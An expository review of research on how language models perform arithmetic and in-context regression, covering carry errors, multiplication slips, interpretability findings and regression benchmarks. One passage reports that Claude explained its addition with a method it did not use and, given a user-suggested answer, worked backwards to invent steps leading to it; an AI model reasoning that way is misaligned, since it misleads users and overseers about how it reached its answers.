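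where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the total for the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11. For the hundreds column, the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the sum is 651.

A small error in the estimate doesn't change the carry when the potential is 1.51, but it can when the potential is near a whole number. In 195 + 392 + 111 = 698, the potential is 1.98, so if the model overestimates it by 0.02, it carries 2 instead of 1 and starts its answer with 7 instead of 6.

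Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads and writes one digit per token, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Off-by-one errors were common when the potential was close to a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fitted the pattern well (R² = 0.80). At that noise level, their formula gives a 34% chance of a wrong carry at a potential of 1.98, about 2% at 1.9 and almost none at 1.51.

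They also trained small classifiers to read the carry and the column total from the model's internal activity. Digits rebuilt from these two readings were correct 86.7% of the time. The carry was the larger source of error, since substituting its true value raised accuracy to 96.0%, while substituting the true column total raised it only to 90.5%.

This account fits the Google results well. When a model adds two numbers, a close carry is a column whose potential lies between 0.9 and 1.1. With noise of 0.05, almost all wrong carries would fall in that range. However, the noise estimate comes from one small model, and nobody has shown that Claude or GPT-5 carries this way.

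Noisy quantisation and the one-digit shortcut also make different predictions about sums like 147 + 255, where the tens digits add up to 9. Under the shortcut, these sums are hard whatever the ones digits are, but under noisy quantisation the error rate depends heavily on the ones digits. If they add up to 0, the potential is 0.90 and a noise level of 0.05 produces a wrong carry about 2% of the time. If they add up to 9, the potential is 0.99 and the carry is wrong 42% of the time. Averaged over all pairs of ones digits, the carry would be right about 73% of the time, which is close to Mistral-7B's 71% and 77% on the hard sums. The match may be luck, since the noise level comes from another model, but noise explains those scores more easily than blind guessing does.

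### What wrong products look like

Multiplication takes more work than addition because long multiplication involves multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other and then adding up the results. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether noisy quantisation also explains models' multiplication errors. In October 2026 they gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small open models. These included every problem with one- or two-digit numbers, and random samples of problems up to three digits by four. The prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left almost no room for working.

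Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% right, the larger Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4%, and Llama-3.2-3B got 25.0%. Qwen3.5-2B was much less accurate on longer numbers. It got 66.6% right when neither number had more than two digits, but only 26.5% when both had three.

Its wrong answers were usually close, with an average error of 1.1%, or about 33 for a product near 3,000. Estimating the answer by rounding the two numbers would catch a result that was ten times too big, but probably not an error this small.

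When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote had the same parity as the correct one (both odd or both even) 92.7% of the time. If the correct digit was 8, for example, the model was much more likely to write 6 or 4 than 7 or 9. Wrong digits chosen at random would match in parity only 44.4% of the time, since four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one.

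Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. They have not yet tested this by examining the model's internals. The effect was much weaker in the other two Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it is not general to how language models multiply. In the highest columns of the longest products, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one instead.

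Noisy quantisation did not explain the errors in products of two-digit numbers. Its best-fitting curve predicted them worse than a flat line. One likely reason is that carries are much larger in multiplication. The carry potential is always below 3 in a sum of three numbers, but it reaches 17 in 99 × 99, because the tens column contains 81 + 81 plus a carry of 8. Accuracy still generally fell as the number of columns with a carry rose.

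*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested larger products. It scored each problem's difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the two factors by the number of nonzero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 16 and a product of two five-digit numbers with no zeros scores 100. Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models were tested on 10,000 problems, presented as text, images or audio. Accuracy fell sharply as the score rose, and was often near zero above 100. The models could read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, so Balter and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to calculation.

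### Slips in written multiplication

Models also make mistakes when they write out a multiplication. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 by long multiplication. It correctly wrote 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, but made an execution error when it added them, getting 4,858 instead of 4,898.

OpenAI's o3-mini made a similar mistake on 1,234,567 × 8,901,234, in a transcript published with *are llms any good at mental math*, an informal test from May 2025. It correctly rewrote the second number as 9,000,000 − 98,766, but then rewrote 98,766 as 100,000 − 234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234. Every later line followed correctly from that one, so the final answer was wrong by 1,234,567,000, or about 0.01%. The same model at a higher reasoning setting split the number differently and got the right answer.

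Written steps also have to be small enough for the model to carry out. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained very small models to write out multiplication in a fixed layout. The models got the single-digit products right but failed at the end, where they had to add as many as nine numbers in one step. Their multiplication accuracy never rose above 8% in the main comparison.

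### Perfect scores in 2026

These results seem hard to reconcile with *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check. Its June 2026 update reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 products right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. That problem scores 324 on Balter and colleagues' scale, far above the score at which their models' accuracy approached zero.

The 35 products were seven fixed problems, each asked five times, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. A perfect score shows that a model can solve these seven problems repeatedly, but it gives little evidence of how often the model would solve other nine-digit problems, since the check contains only one. The digits in the larger problems also run mostly in sequence, so some of the answers could have appeared in the model's training text.

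The comparison with the previous year is also flawed. In May 2025, no model passed the nine-digit problem, but the marking software could have marked a correct answer wrong. It had rounded the correct product, which is too long for JavaScript to store exactly as an ordinary number. The 2026 update fixed this without retesting the older models. The error doesn't affect the improvement on slightly shorter problems. In 2025, only 10% of the models solved the seven-digit problem.

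Much of the gap between these scores and Bie and colleagues' results probably comes from whether the models could write out their work. The 2025 transcripts show models working through the multiplication at length, while the Google prompt asked for just the answer. Bie and colleagues don't report their reasoning settings, and some of their models may have reasoned without showing it. However, GPT-5 with written reasoning could total more than 2,000 two-digit numbers in Sinha and colleagues' test, which suggests that it reasoned much less before answering Bie and colleagues' long sums.

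*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) compared two reasoning settings of the same model, Gemini 3, on tasks that included arithmetic, comparing decimals and converting between formats. On inputs longer than the usual range, accuracy rose from 63.4% at the minimal setting to 85.0% at the high setting, which used about 21 times as many tokens. On shorter inputs, accuracy was lower at the high setting, falling from 92.5% to 86.4%, so more reasoning sometimes introduced errors. Replies at the minimal setting averaged 169 tokens, so they may have included some working as well as the answer.

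The wording of the prompt matters mainly when it changes how much the model writes. *Emotion Prompts Don't Help. Reasoning Does*, another informal test, tried adding ten different phrases to a multiplication prompt on 40 models from around 2025. "Think step by step" improved results on four- to seven-digit problems by 17–20%, but none of the phrases helped with eight- to ten-digit problems, where scores stayed near zero. Threats, praise and the promise of $500 did not improve results. With only ten problems per model and prompt, the results for individual models are unreliable.

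The length of the numbers is a weaker explanation. Bie and colleagues used numbers of up to 100 digits, while the multiplication check went up to only nine digits. But multiplying two nine-digit numbers by the school method takes 81 single-digit products and many additions, which is more work than adding two 100-digit numbers.

Newer models have also become better at answering directly, though not with every release. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) switched off reasoning, gave each model ten solved examples, and then asked for the product of two four-digit numbers. On 1,000 such problems, GPT-5.2 got 33.2% right and GPT-5.5 got 98.5%, but Claude Opus 4.6 got 65.7%, down from 71.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

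GPT-5.5's ability to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps also limits what we can conclude from experiments on very small models. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes models with two to twelve layers that stayed below 1% accuracy on four-digit products after standard training. The article attributes this to their inability to store earlier results while producing later digits, and says that making such models larger wouldn't help.

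Other recent models varied widely in the June 2026 check. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 34 out of 35, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 10. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra, and none repeats the 100-digit sums with the models that got perfect scores in multiplication. The best current models therefore likely have lower error rates than the 2025 models, but how much lower is unknown.

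## What the model's internals show about arithmetic

Researchers can study how a model calculates by looking at its internals as well as its mistakes. They record the model's internal numbers while it works on a sum, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. Most of these studies use small models that answer directly, and sums whose answers fit in one token, so the whole calculation happens in a single pass.

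### How researchers trace a calculation

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, then a block of thousands of neurons processes each token separately. Each neuron produces one number, its activation. The larger the activation, the further the neuron moves the token's embedding in a particular direction.

Researchers can test what information a model's activations contain by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from them. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their accuracy at detecting carries rose from about layer 14 and was almost perfect by layer 19. But other probes could identify the sum at about the same depth, so there was no clear sign that the model worked out the carries first and then used them.

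A probe can show that information is present, but researchers have to intervene to show that the model uses it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this with activation patching in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68 and on an unrelated one such as 21 + 17. Then they reran the first problem with one component's activations replaced by those from the second. If this makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component matters to the answer.

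In another method, ablation, researchers set a component's activations to zero or to their average over many problems, so that they no longer carry information about the current problem. If researchers ablate everything outside a small group of components and the model still gets the answer, that group is enough to produce it.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers traced the computation of 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to translate the model's activations into features, each of which responds to a recognizable kind of input. They then mapped which features contributed to which others.

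Some features on the two input numbers respond to the last digit, such as "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", and others respond to the approximate size. The calculation then splits into parallel paths. On one path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". This works like an entry in a memorized addition table. On another, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" activates one for "the sum is near 92". Later features combine the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

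Neither path carries a 1. The tens digit comes from the estimate, which can be a few units off without changing the answer. But if the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85. Someone marking that answer would probably think the model had forgotten to carry.

The researchers tested this account by suppressing features. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the last-digit path shut down, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should likewise have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. So the paths are real, but this description of them is incomplete.

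The researchers also asked Claude for the sum in one word, and then asked how it got 95. Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the features behind this 95 were the same as before. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding in a single pass.

This is a single example, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the researchers could have missed a carry. But Claude's explanation is poor evidence of one, because a model can write the same explanation for any sum whose answer it has seen.

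Written steps in a long calculation can affect the answer that follows them, and Dalton's experiment with Olmo suggests that they do. Claude gave its explanation after writing 95, so the explanation couldn't have affected that answer. A model may find the 15 in "6 + 9 = 15" with the same lookup feature. The line would then poorly describe what happened inside the model, but the rest of the calculation could still depend on it.

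Anthropic's researchers also found a case in which Claude's written steps matched its internal ones. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, its features showed that it computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. On a harder problem where the user had suggested an answer, Claude instead worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it.

### Adding by rotation

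Two broader accounts of internal arithmetic come from studies of smaller open models. In the first, a model represents each number as a position on several circles and adds by rotating around them. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

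They found that nine quantities capture much of what a model's activations encode about a number *a*. One is *a* itself. The other eight are pairs

cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)  for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair gives a position on a circle, and the position repeats every *T* numbers. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 share one position, so the position gives the last digit. On the circle with period 2, the position shows whether the number is odd or even. Combining a circle with a straight line gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix.

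Adding 36 and 59 on the period-10 circle means starting at 6 and moving 9 places, past 0, to 5. On the period-100 circle, it means starting at 36 and moving 59 places to 95. The period-100 circle is enough in principle, but neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that this is why models also have circles with shorter periods. On the period-2 circle, for example, 95 is directly opposite 94 and 96.

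Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether the models use this structure. They changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's activations with a reconstruction of the original number's activations, built from the nine quantities alone. They measured how much this raised GPT-J's score for the original answer. At the best layer, the reconstruction raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full original activations and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The circles without the straight line raised it by 6.83, so they account for most of the reconstruction's effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

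In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the rotation itself. They suspect that the neurons use identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they show only that the neurons' inputs and outputs have the right shapes. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models, and the helix accounted less well for some other operations, such as multiplying by 1.5.

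More recent work on Llama 3.1 8B comes closer to explaining the missing step. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found a group of neurons in layer 18 that adds on several circles at once. The full paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), sorts these neurons by the period of their circle. For period 5, the outputs of six neurons add up to an arrow that points roughly to the correct remainder. When the researchers moved the result around the circles, the model's answer to a question about months changed to match. But they had to make the signal many times stronger than normal, and Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete.

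The case for rotation rests on the interventions, because periodic patterns alone would be much weaker evidence. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found such patterns at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in training text. They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM's pattern at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's, but a probe could read the last digit from it no better than by guessing.

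### Adding by many partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, but reached a different conclusion. They describe the models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules, none of which can do a sum alone.

Researchers first used patching to find the components that matter in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads and most of the neuron blocks accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve. Within the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or 1.5% of the neurons in each layer.

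The researchers then plotted each of these neurons' activations against the two input numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result, 158, lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a result that leaves a particular remainder. Many of these neurons raise the score of 158 a little, directly or through later layers, and together they can make it the highest. A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind.

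Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy more on the problems that rule applies to than on other problems, as expected if the rules matter. Accuracy on the rule's problems fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. It didn't fall to zero, partly because each answer draws on several rules.

Nikankin and colleagues also looked at why Llama 3 8B gets some problems wrong. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more applicable rules on average, although the researchers had expected that too few might apply. The difference was that the rules' total support for the correct number was slightly lower for the wrong answers.

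On this account, a wrong direct answer is hard to classify as either a method error or an execution error, because a wrong number can score highest even when each rule is reasonable.

The researchers chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognize, so they may have missed others. They also note that their models store several digits in one token, and that models with one token per digit might work differently.

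### Can both accounts be right?

Both studies examined two of the same models, so differences between models can't fully explain their disagreement. Part of it comes from scale, because Kantamneni and Tegmark look at the pattern that many activations form together, while Nikankin and colleagues look at neurons one at a time. A neuron that takes input from the period-2 circle responds to even numbers, so when examined alone it seems to implement a rule about even numbers.

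Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this connection by approximating the activations of GPT-J's most important neurons with waves of the same four periods. When they replaced the real activations with these approximations, the model kept about 75% of its performance, so the circles explain much of what the neurons do, but not all of it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "ends in 5" fit the circles well, but features for sums that start with particular digits do not.

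*Modular Arithmetic* (2025), also by Baeumel and colleagues, gives a third description, in which separate groups of neurons handle the ones, tens and hundreds digits. The paper found this even in Llama 3 8B, which has three-digit tokens. In a small exploratory check, some neurons in these groups seemed to follow rules like those Nikankin and colleagues described. One neuron in the ones group, for example, responded when the result was even. The paper suggests that each rule is a single neuron's rough approximation of a step that the larger group carries out.

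It is still unclear how well these findings fit together. Perfect rotation would add every pair of numbers correctly, but GPT-J got almost a fifth of its sums wrong. Its circles may be imprecise, or it may rely on rules that work better for some numbers than for others. Bolton and colleagues cite evidence for imprecision from Štefánik and colleagues, who could predict a model's accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer followed a sine wave. Separate circles might also explain why Qwen3.5-2B often got a digit wrong but its parity right.

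In all of these accounts, a direct answer comes from several partial calculations running in parallel, and none describes the model working through the columns from right to left.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

The Claude study suggests that the model can reuse this unusual method of adding when a problem is written differently. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

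Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, examined this more systematically in three small Llama 3 models. They wrote the same problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. No interpreter ran the code, so the model had to supply the result itself. Accuracy varied widely between formats, as the results for 2,520 multiplication problems show:

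| Model | Symbols | Word problems | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 48.2% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 49.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 65.3% | 96.9% |

Despite these differences, the most important neurons overlapped across the formats. In the later layers, keeping only the shared neurons preserved nearly all of the model's performance in addition and subtraction. Removing them badly reduced performance, while removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

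Naganna and colleagues then took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures occur because the same neurons behave differently, not because the model uses different neurons.

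This is good evidence that the later layers produce answers in much the same way in every format. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed. The activations came from a run that had reached the right answer, and from layers where that answer was already forming, so the transplant may have supplied the answer instead of repairing the calculation. The model may have failed earlier, when extracting the numbers and the operation from the text. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests this, since it found that the attention heads that were enough to route numbers in plain sums were not enough for word problems or code.

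The shared neurons also don't do exactly the same job in every format. For addition, 53.9% of them matched the same types of rule in all three formats, but the average over the four operations was only 30.6%.

### Why small transformers fail to learn multiplication

The studies described above looked at methods that models had already learned. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared a model that learned a method with one that didn't. They trained small transformers, with two layers of four attention heads each, to multiply two four-digit numbers. The models read and wrote the ones digit first, so they didn't have to produce the leading digit before working out the carries.

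A model trained the standard way on 80,800 problems with their answers got fewer than 1% of answers entirely right, which is the failure UChicago News described. It got about 81% of the individual digits right, and more training didn't raise that figure.

The trouble was in the middle of the answer. The model soon learned the ones digit, the tens digit and the leading digit, and later the hundreds, but it never learned the four digits in between. These are harder because each one depends on many products. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two factors *a* and *b*. The running sum for column *k* is

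*ĉₖ* = (the sum of all products *aᵢbⱼ* with *i* + *j* = *k*) + the carry from column *k* − 1.

The last digit of *ĉₖ* goes into the answer, and the rest is the next carry. In 47 × 36, the first running sum is 7 × 6 = 42, so the model should write 2 and carry 4. The second is 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 49, so it should write 9 and carry 4 again. The third is 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, which makes the answer 1,692. With four-digit factors, a middle column can need four new products and a carry that depends on all the earlier products.

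Bai and colleagues then trained a model of the same small size on examples that at first included written steps, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. They removed a few tokens from these steps after each round of training, until only the problem and the answer were left. This model got 100% of its test problems right without writing any steps.

In the successful model, attention heads in the first layer each picked out a pair of digits, and the model stored information about their product at an earlier token. Heads in the second layer then collected the products needed for the current column. Probes could read the running sum much more accurately from this model than from the one that had failed. The successful model also represented the ten digits using waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, like those in the larger models.

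If the failed model lacked the running sum, teaching it to track that sum should help. Bai and colleagues went back to standard training, with no written steps, but added a term to the training loss. At each digit of the answer, a linear readout from two attention heads in the second layer predicted *ĉₖ*, and the added term was the squared error of that prediction. With this change, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy.

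The models that succeeded had the same two layers and four heads as the one that failed, so the fault lay in training and not in the architecture, although UChicago News points to the architecture. Standard training had settled on weights that no small adjustment would improve, even though much better weights existed, which is consistent with the circuit theorems.

The extra signal can be used only when someone knows the right intermediate values and supplies them. The result also doesn't show that special training is necessary. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with two billion weights that reached 95% after ordinary fine-tuning, and GPT-5.5 rarely gets such products wrong even with its reasoning switched off.

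*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that integer multiplication is difficult because the problem is written as a single line of digits. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a model with 321 weights is enough. But the person who designs the grid has already worked out which digits belong together, which a language model has to learn from a line of tokens.

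## Predicting from examples with a direct answer

Language models are often accurate at in-context regression even when they answer directly, writing only the missing output without stating a rule. Measuring the accuracy of these predictions is much easier than working out how the models make them.

### Early results with GPT-4 and Claude 3

In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) tested 12 language models on noiseless data they generated from formulas. In each prompt, they listed 50 examples under neutral labels such as "Feature 0" and "Output", gave the inputs of a 51st, and told the model to write only its best estimate of the output. They repeated each test with 100 random datasets, and gave the same examples to standard regression methods at their default settings and to crude methods such as predicting the average output.

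In one linear task, only one of three inputs affected the output. Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, close to linear regression's 0.12. GPT-4's average error was 2.26, lower than that of two methods that combine many decision trees, gradient boosting (2.58) and random forests (5.32). Tree methods approximate a straight line with a series of steps, so they are poorly suited to this task. But every language model also beat the crude methods on all the linear tasks.

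The best-known result comes from a standard test function called Friedman #2:

*y* = √(*x*₁² + (*x*₂*x*₃ − 1/(*x*₂*x*₄))²)

Only linear regression that also used the squares and products of the inputs did better than Claude 3 Opus. In a follow-up test, Opus was off by 6.4 on average and GPT-4 by 32.8, on outputs that can reach about 1,760. But the function is easier than it looks, because 1/(*x*₂*x*₄) never exceeds 0.008 over the ranges in the test. This means *x*₄ hardly matters and the output is usually close to *x*₂ times *x*₃, so a method can do well by approximating that product closely.

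The models did worse on outputs from randomly initialised neural networks, which don't follow a familiar formula. Claude 3 Opus had an average rank of 4 on Friedman's three functions and 17 on the networks, where it lost to some nearest-neighbour methods, which predict by averaging the outputs of the most similar examples. Vacareanu and colleagues also compared the models with 70 versions of this approach on other datasets, and Claude 3 Opus beat all 70 on every one. So it was probably doing more than averaging the outputs of similar examples.

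### Comparison with an ideal learner

Beating other methods doesn't show how much better a model could have done. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* by drawing their functions from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a way of generating random functions, and its kernel determines how closely the outputs at neighbouring inputs agree. They used one kernel that produces smooth curves and one that produces jagged ones, each with a length scale of 1 or 8. The length scale controls how quickly outputs become unrelated as their inputs move apart.

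They drew 200 functions from each of these four kernels, for functions of one, two, three and four inputs. The inputs were random numbers between 0 and 29, and each output included some noise. The prompt contained between 0 and 49 examples and an instruction to give the number "without any additional text". The main tests used Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights.

The researchers plotted each model's average error between two reference lines. The lower line is the error of an ideal learner that is given the kernel and uses it to calculate how informative each example is about the new input. The upper line is the expected error from copying the output of the example whose input is closest to the new one.

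With more examples, the models' errors generally approached the ideal learner's and stayed well below the copying line. The 14-billion-weight model was noticeably better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion one brought no further improvement. For functions with a short length scale, the models sometimes had lower errors than the ideal learner after a few examples. No method can beat a truly ideal learner on average, so this probably reflects chance or an imperfect reference.

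The copying line is easier to beat than it sounds, because copying an output also copies its noise. Akata and colleagues give the functions and the noise the same variance, 0.001, so copying misses by about 0.036 on average even when the closest input is identical to the new one. The average miss rises to as much as 0.050 when the closest input is far away. Always predicting 0, the average of all the functions, also misses by 0.036. A model that knew the function exactly would still miss by about 0.025, because it couldn't predict the noise in the new output. A model could therefore stay below the copying line by learning little more than the average output.

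Closeness to the ideal learner is better evidence of learning, at least where the ideal learner does much better than a constant guess. Akata and colleagues were particularly impressed that errors were no higher with four inputs than with one. But 49 points are sparse in four dimensions, so even an ideal learner may do little better than a guess near the average.

Other models did less well. Llama-3.1-70B beat the copying line only occasionally, so it often did worse than a program that always writes 0. The Gemma 3 models did better, and the Mistral models did very poorly.

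### Do models expect rough functions?

To investigate what kind of function the models seemed biased toward, Akata and colleagues also calculated how probable each prediction would be under Gaussian processes with different kernels. With one input, the predictions were most probable under the jagged kernel, even when the true function was smooth. People, by contrast, tend to expect smooth functions.

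This measure is biased toward jagged kernels, as the researchers acknowledge. A jagged kernel gives wide forecasts because it lets the output change a lot within a short distance. A prediction of 55 is far more probable under a forecast of "50, give or take 20" than under "50, give or take 1", whatever method produced the prediction. Even when the researchers scored predictions from a Gaussian process with the smooth kernel, the jagged kernel scored higher. After they corrected for the width of the forecasts, smoother kernels fitted the language models better in some cases, although short length scales still fitted better than long ones. With three or four inputs, the smooth kernel scored highest even without the correction.

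Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, give another reason to doubt that language models have a general bias toward roughness. They showed GPT-4o two points and asked for the outputs at many other inputs, each in a separate request. The answers still formed coherent curves.

Akata and colleagues trained Qwen-3 models further on smooth functions, adjusting only a small set of added weights. They trained one version on the correct outputs and another by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for smaller errors. Both kinds of training brought the errors on new functions closer to the ideal learner's, so the original models had not reached the limit of what their architecture allows. On jagged functions, the version trained on correct outputs often made predictions that fitted worse than before, while the reinforcement-learning version's usually fitted better. The researchers see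 this as some evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better. The bias towards jagged kernels matters less here, because the comparison uses the same kernel before and after training.

### Learning from examples and recalling facts

The examples in these tests had no meaning, so the models had only the numbers to learn from. In real data, an input might be a car's mileage and the output its price, and a model has already learned something in training about how the two are related. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) tried to separate the effect of this prior knowledge from the effect of the examples. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B data on used-car prices, US insurance costs and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programs. Some prompts used the real names of the inputs, some used labels such as "Feature 1", and some kept the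 real names but replaced the outputs with random numbers.

Examples with random outputs led to the worst predictions, and adding more of them made the predictions worse. The models must have been using the outputs, since random ones would otherwise have done no harm. Real names helped, especially with 10 examples, but with 100, prompts with and without names gave similar results. Nafar and colleagues conclude that in-context regression mixes learning and recall, in proportions that depend on the prompt.

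Newer models behave similarly. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 20 scientific datasets. The study measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average output, and negative for worse ones. Given variable names but no examples, the models had a median R² of −0.335, so recall alone was not enough. With five examples, each model's median was between 0.177 and 0.429, while the three best standard methods scored between −0.066 and 0.015. With 100 examples, the models and the standard methods were about equal.

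The names had to match the numbers to help. The table below shows how much each kind of name raised the median R² with five examples, compared with prompts without names.

| Names in the prompt | Change in R² |
|---|---|
| Correct names | +0.343 |
| Correct names, but values on a different scale | +0.234 |
| Correct names attached to the wrong inputs | +0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

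Ma and colleagues then designed examples that were ambiguous without the names of the inputs. In one task, the model predicted how far a beam bends, which depends on its width multiplied by the cube of its depth. Every example had equal width and depth, so the model couldn't tell from the numbers which input was cubed. If both are 2, the product is 2 × 2³ = 16 either way. For a new beam with a width of 1 and a depth of 2, the product is 8 if depth is cubed, which is correct, and 2 if width is cubed, so the predicted bending differs by a factor of four.

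The models mostly followed the names. Across 25 such tasks, swapping the two names moved the prediction towards the swapped roles in 92.1% of comparisons. With neutral labels, the models showed no preference.

When all five examples contradicted the names, the models differed greatly in how much weight they gave the names. Ma and colleagues estimated this weight at 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2, where 0 means the names had no effect and 1 means the examples had none. Relying heavily on names helps when data is scarce and ordinary, but it can make a model discount a few correct measurements that are surprising.

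Examples can also keep a model from using a formula it knows. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 scientific problems with and without ten examples generated by the same formula. The model wrote out its reasoning, so they could see which approach it appeared to take. The examples lowered accuracy in economics from 88.3% to 72.7% and raised it in geoscience from 55.3% to 68.7%. But 32% of the correct geoscience answers with examples lacked a correct derivation. In one economics problem, the model derived the right quantity, then interpolated between two examples instead of using the formula for the last step. It answered 1,544.8 instead of 1,481.5, which is about 4% too high and would count as a good answer in many tests of prediction.

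### Could the models have seen the data before?

A model may also do well because its training text contained the test data or the function behind it. Vacareanu and colleagues tried to rule this out by inventing new functions. One of them was a line with waves:

*y* = *x* + 10 sin(5π*x*/100) + 10 cos(6π*x*/100)

for inputs between 0 and 100. Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models. They also told the models the names of the Friedman functions, which might have helped them recall stored examples, but found no significant effect.

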